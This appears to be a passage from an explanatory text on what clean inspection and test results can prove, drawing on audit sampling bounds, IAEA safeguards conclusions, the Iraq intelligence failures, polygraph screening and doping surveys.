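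The average would be the right figure if she knew the mixture of offenders and it stayed the same. But 90 of the 100 offenders who passed are careful, and the careless ones can learn from them once the test is known. If a party knows the test, β must be calculated for the best evasion, as in the treaty model. This harms innocent parties, who cannot show their innocence by passing a test that an informed cheat would also pass.

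### No faults in 300 draws

A random sample that contains no faults can still put an upper limit on how common faults are. Suppose the auditor draws 300 invoices at random and finds them all genuine. If 1 per cent of all the invoices were false, the chance of drawing no false ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent are false.

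For any number of draws n, the bound is the fault rate p at which a clean sample would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

At 95 per cent confidence, 30 clean draws limit the fault rate to about 10 per cent, and 3,000 limit it to about 0.1 per cent. This confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean sample would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95 per cent.

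The calculation assumes that she recognises every false invoice she draws. If her check exposes only half of them, 300 draws give the same bound as 150 would with a perfect check, and the bound rises to 2 per cent. If the bookkeeper's forgeries always deceive her, the sample gives no bound.

The bound also covers only the sampling frame, the list from which she draws. Suppose the company has 10,000 invoices, and only the 8,000 for $1,000 or more are on her list. Her 300 draws allow for up to about 80 false invoices on the list, but all 2,000 of the others could be false. Her bound for the whole company is therefore 2,080 in 10,000, or 20.8 per cent. Ten times as many draws would reduce it only to 20.1 per cent.

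### Declared and undeclared nuclear material

The IAEA makes a similar distinction in its annual conclusions about nuclear material. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its material and inspectors verify the declaration, which serves as their sampling frame. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and reached these conclusions:

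| Conclusion for 2024 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; the evaluation of possible undeclared material was unfinished | 61 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; no additional protocol in force | 31 |
| The particular items or facilities under safeguards raised no problem (five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan) | 8 |
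| No conclusion | 15 |

The conclusion in the top row is much harder to reach, because there is no list of undeclared sites to sample from. The IAEA has to look for indications of undeclared material and activities in all the information it can get (IAEA, 2025). How much it learns from finding none depends on how likely it was to notice any that existed, which is why the additional protocol matters. For 2025, the agency again reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

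The fifteen states in the bottom row have an old agreement designed for countries with little or no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, it suspends both their duty to send the agency an initial report on that material and the agency's right to carry out verification. Most of these states probably have nothing to hide, but without verification guilty and innocent states are equally sure to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The agency's board recognised this weakness in 2005, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for these states.

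The amount of checking is a poor guide to what a clean result covers. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. If the seals were a random sample and all were intact, the upper bound on the share of broken seals would be about 1 in 8,000. But a seal protects only a container or room that inspectors already know about. Satellite images can cover other places, although they seldom show what happens indoors.

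Inspectors can account correctly for declared material and still miss undeclared work, as happened in Iraq. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors did not visit. Avenhaus and colleagues list Iraq and North Korea among the "perceived failures" that influenced later research on inspection. The IAEA adopted the model for the additional protocol in 1997.

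The IAEA has had difficulty verifying both undeclared and declared material in Iran. It concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, but could not determine whether the material from them was still outside safeguards. Since 2025 it has also been unable to check most of the material that Iran declared. Its inspectors left after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that June, and Iran suspended cooperation.

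The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, almost all of which inspectors had verified. A year later the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The only declared facility inspectors had been able to visit during the reporting period was the Bushehr power plant. The agency did not infer that Iran had diverted the uranium, but told Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to rule out diversion.

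Evidence can be missing through no fault of the observed party. The European Union notes that the IAEA could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material because of conditions outside Ukraine's control. The agency therefore did not draw its broader conclusion for Ukraine, although it found nothing to suggest that Ukraine was developing weapons.

### Treating silence as proof of concealment

The discovery in 1991 of Iraq's hidden nuclear weapons programme made American intelligence analysts reluctant to trust negative inspection results from Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, their own investigators found that Iraq had destroyed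 its chemical stocks in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme.

A commission appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had started by assuming that Iraq still had the weapons it had once hidden. The commission thought this assumption understandable, given Iraq's record, but found that analysts had come to demand proof that it was false. They discounted evidence against it and took the lack of evidence for it as a sign of Iraq's skill at deception.

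The commission also found that analysts had misread satellite photographs. They reported growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but part of the apparent growth came from American satellites photographing those sites more often, which made lorries that had been there all along more likely to appear in a picture.

Probability theory does not allow a tester to treat both a discovery and a clean result as evidence of guilt. Before a test, the probability of guilt has to equal the average of the probabilities that she would hold after each result, weighted by how likely the results are:

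p = P(flag) × P(guilty if flagged) + P(pass) × P(guilty if passed).

In the test with 90 per cent detection, the authority flags 135 firms, of which 90 are cheating, and passes 865, of which ten are cheating. The probability of guilt rises from 10 to 67 per cent after a flag and falls to 1.2 per cent after a pass. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the number of firms in each group, is the original 10 per cent, so if a flag raises the probability of guilt, a pass has to lower it.

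An analyst could reply that Iraq hid its weapons too well for inspectors to find them, which is a fair reason to learn little from their failure. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that the weapons exist. He thinks an inspection would find them 30 per cent of the time if they do, and would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if they don't. One clean inspection reduces his confidence only to 87 per cent, but ten reduce it to 30 per cent if each has an independent chance of success. If he thinks that no inspection could succeed, he can stay at 90 per cent after any number of them. But clean inspections cannot raise his confidence above 90 per cent, and he needs other reasons for that figure.

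A clean result counts against a party when the guilty are more likely to pass than the innocent. The bookkeeper who forged every missing note overnight had records slightly more complete than an honest bookkeeper's would usually be. But then a few missing notes would have counted in his favour. A tester can guard against treating either result as evidence of guilt by writing down, before she looks, what she would conclude from each.

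Refusing an inspection is a separate result from passing one, and it can reasonably raise suspicion. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 parties are guilty, and that they respond as follows:

| What happens | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party obstructs the inspection | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Inspectors find something suspicious | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Inspectors find nothing | 20 | 792 | 2.5% |

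Observing obstruction more than triples the probability of guilt, yet most parties that obstruct are innocent. They may be protecting other secrets. Iraq obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s after destroying its chemical weapons, and Saddam Hussein later told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was. According to the IAEA, Iran said it refused access in 2026 because attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable. A tester has to consider how often an innocent party in the same position would refuse.

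An investigator learns less from silence if she never asked for evidence. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies the reports that American hospitals send about patients waiting for a liver transplant. Sicker patients have higher priority. Hospitals must update each patient's test results at intervals of between a week and a year, depending on how ill the patient is, and may send new results sooner. The paper cites research by Gordon and colleagues showing that hospitals promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and tend to delay reporting those that lower it.

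If a hospital sends nothing between the required updates, officials cannot tell whether it has no new result or is withholding one. They can ask for more frequent tests, but these are expensive and tire patients. In Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's model, where officials commit to a rule in advance, the best rule often requires another test only when the last one favoured the outcome the hospital wants. A patient who was very ill at the last report would then need a new test to keep a high place on the list. The rule therefore requires extra tests when the hospital would otherwise have most reason to stay silent.

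### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph examiner asks questions while recording the person's heart rate and other bodily responses, and infers from these responses whether the person is lying. American security agencies have used the polygraph to screen employees, most of whom are loyal. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines how well this works, using an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90 per cent of the time.

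The agency can choose how suspicious a chart must look before the employee fails. The council works out the results for a sensitive setting, which catches most of the spies, and a strict one, which accuses few loyal employees:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
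| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 1,200 |

Each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test, so a pass at the strict setting gives the agency very little further assurance. The test at that setting is right about more than 99.5 per cent of employees, but the agency would be right about 99.9 per cent if it passed everybody. The National Research Council concludes that programmes that fail very few people, as those of the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI did, must miss most deceivers.

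These figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 in the laboratory studies, and it thinks even this is higher than agencies achieve in practice. In most of those studies, volunteers lied about a mock crime and had little to lose. In studies of real investigations, examiners sometimes knew the other evidence, and researchers often had no independent way of knowing who had lied.

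Investigators often learn the truth from a confession, and an examiner usually presses for one only after someone fails a lie detector test. A liar who passes is therefore unlikely to confess, so researchers may never learn that the test was wrong. If they counted only cases that ended in a confession, a test that missed half of all liars could appear to miss none.

None of the figures in the table allows for spies who have learned to pass a polygraph test. The National Research Council found that people can deliberately alter every bodily response the polygraph measures, and that some methods of doing so apparently work in the laboratory. Nobody knew whether an examiner trained to look for these methods would notice them. The council also found no evidence on whether innocent people could use them to improve their chances of passing.

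If trained spies could pass as often as loyal employees, the sensitive setting would catch an average of 1.6 of the ten instead of eight. It would still accuse 1,598 loyal employees, and someone who passed would have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy as before the test. The evidence does not show that spies can pass that often. But a foreign intelligence service has the money and motive to train them, so an agency cannot safely assume it would catch spies at the rate measured in untrained volunteers.

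The council accepted that polygraph screening might still deter spies and produce confessions. Both effects depend on what employees believe about the machine. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. It was more worried that officials who believed in the polygraph might relax other precautions once an employee had passed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. His case shows how much harm a single missed spy can do, though one case is not enough to estimate how often spies pass.

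Doctors also use imperfect tests on large populations, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies that kept using it to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate. The Energy Department later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In a 2019 review, *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection With the Comparison Question Technique*, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the council's findings still stood.

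### A test that never catches anyone

Suppose an authority tests 1,000 firms every year with a false-alarm probability of 2 per cent. It flags about twenty, investigates them, and finds no wrongdoing. Every firm may be obeying the law because it fears the test, or every firm may be breaking the law in a way that the test flags no more often than honest conduct and that the investigators also miss.

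If g is the share of firms that are cheating, then

share of firms flagged = α(1 − g) + (1 − β)g.

The expected share of cases flagged equals the false-alarm rate α if nobody cheats (g = 0), and also if everybody cheats but the test flags cheats at the same rate as honest people (1 − β = α). More years of the same results cannot separate the two explanations. Intermediate cases are also possible, such as cartels that keep their prices just low enough to pass. The test may also have had no effect because nobody wanted to cheat. The authority needs another kind of evidence to tell these cases apart.

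An agency can check whether its test detects violations by planting some. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Years without a hijacking had not revealed this weakness, because most passengers carry no weapons and successful smugglers don't report themselves.

The bound from a clean sample also applies to tests with planted violations. If a tester plants thirty violations and the inspectors find them all, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that their probability of missing one is at most about 10 per cent, but only for violations like the ones she planted. The people who plan the violations should therefore know as much about the test as a real offender and gain something from beating it. The inspectors must also be unable to recognise a planted violation, or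 they may look harder than usual.

Independent sources can show how much offending a test misses. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of athletes at the 2011 World Championships. Each athlete answered either a question about doping or a harmless one, chosen at random, and only the athlete knew which. A "yes" therefore incriminated nobody, but the researchers could use the total number of "yes" answers to estimate how many athletes had doped. They estimated that about 44 per cent had done so in the past year, whereas about 0.5 per cent of the drug tests at the championships were positive.

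Taken at face value, those figures mean the drug tests caught about one doper in ninety. The comparison is rough, because drugs taken months earlier may have left no trace, and athletes who hurried or misread the instructions may have inflated the survey's estimate. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the low rate of positive tests to be good evidence that few athletes doped.

The third kind of evidence is a change in conduct when the test begins. From the 1987 tax year, the United States required taxpayers to give a Social Security number for each dependent child aged five or over. The number of dependants on tax returns fell by about seven million. Some of the missing children were real, but their parents had not yet obtained numbers for them, or were divorced and had both been claiming them. Many others had probably never existed. Most of the cheats stopped claiming before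 anybody checked, so the rule worked without catching them. If they had all found a way round it, for instance by inventing numbers that the tax office accepted, the total would have stayed about the same.

An authority has to look for such a change in something offenders cannot adjust without giving up their gain. If close bids disappear once a competition authority starts screening for them, the firms may only have spread out their bids, as those in Tsuchiura perhaps did. If the prices cities pay also fall, and prices in similar unscreened markets do not, the screen has probably reduced the profits of collusion.

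| Evidence | If the test deters everyone | If everyone defeats the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in ordinary use | False alarms only | False alarms only |
| Planted violations that use the best evasion | Usually found | Found no more often than false alarms |
| Independent sources | Little offending | Widespread offending |
| Offenders' gains after the test begins | Disappear | Stay about the same |

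Planted violations can lead to a different conclusion from the other evidence, because a test may deter people only by its reputation. If employees believed that a useless polygraph worked, some would-be spies might stay honest, even though the machine would miss every planted liar. The National Research Council expects this deterrent effect to weaken as evidence against the technique accumulates. An agency that relied on the effect would have to keep the results of its own trials secret, but a spy who had passed the test would already know that it can miss liars.
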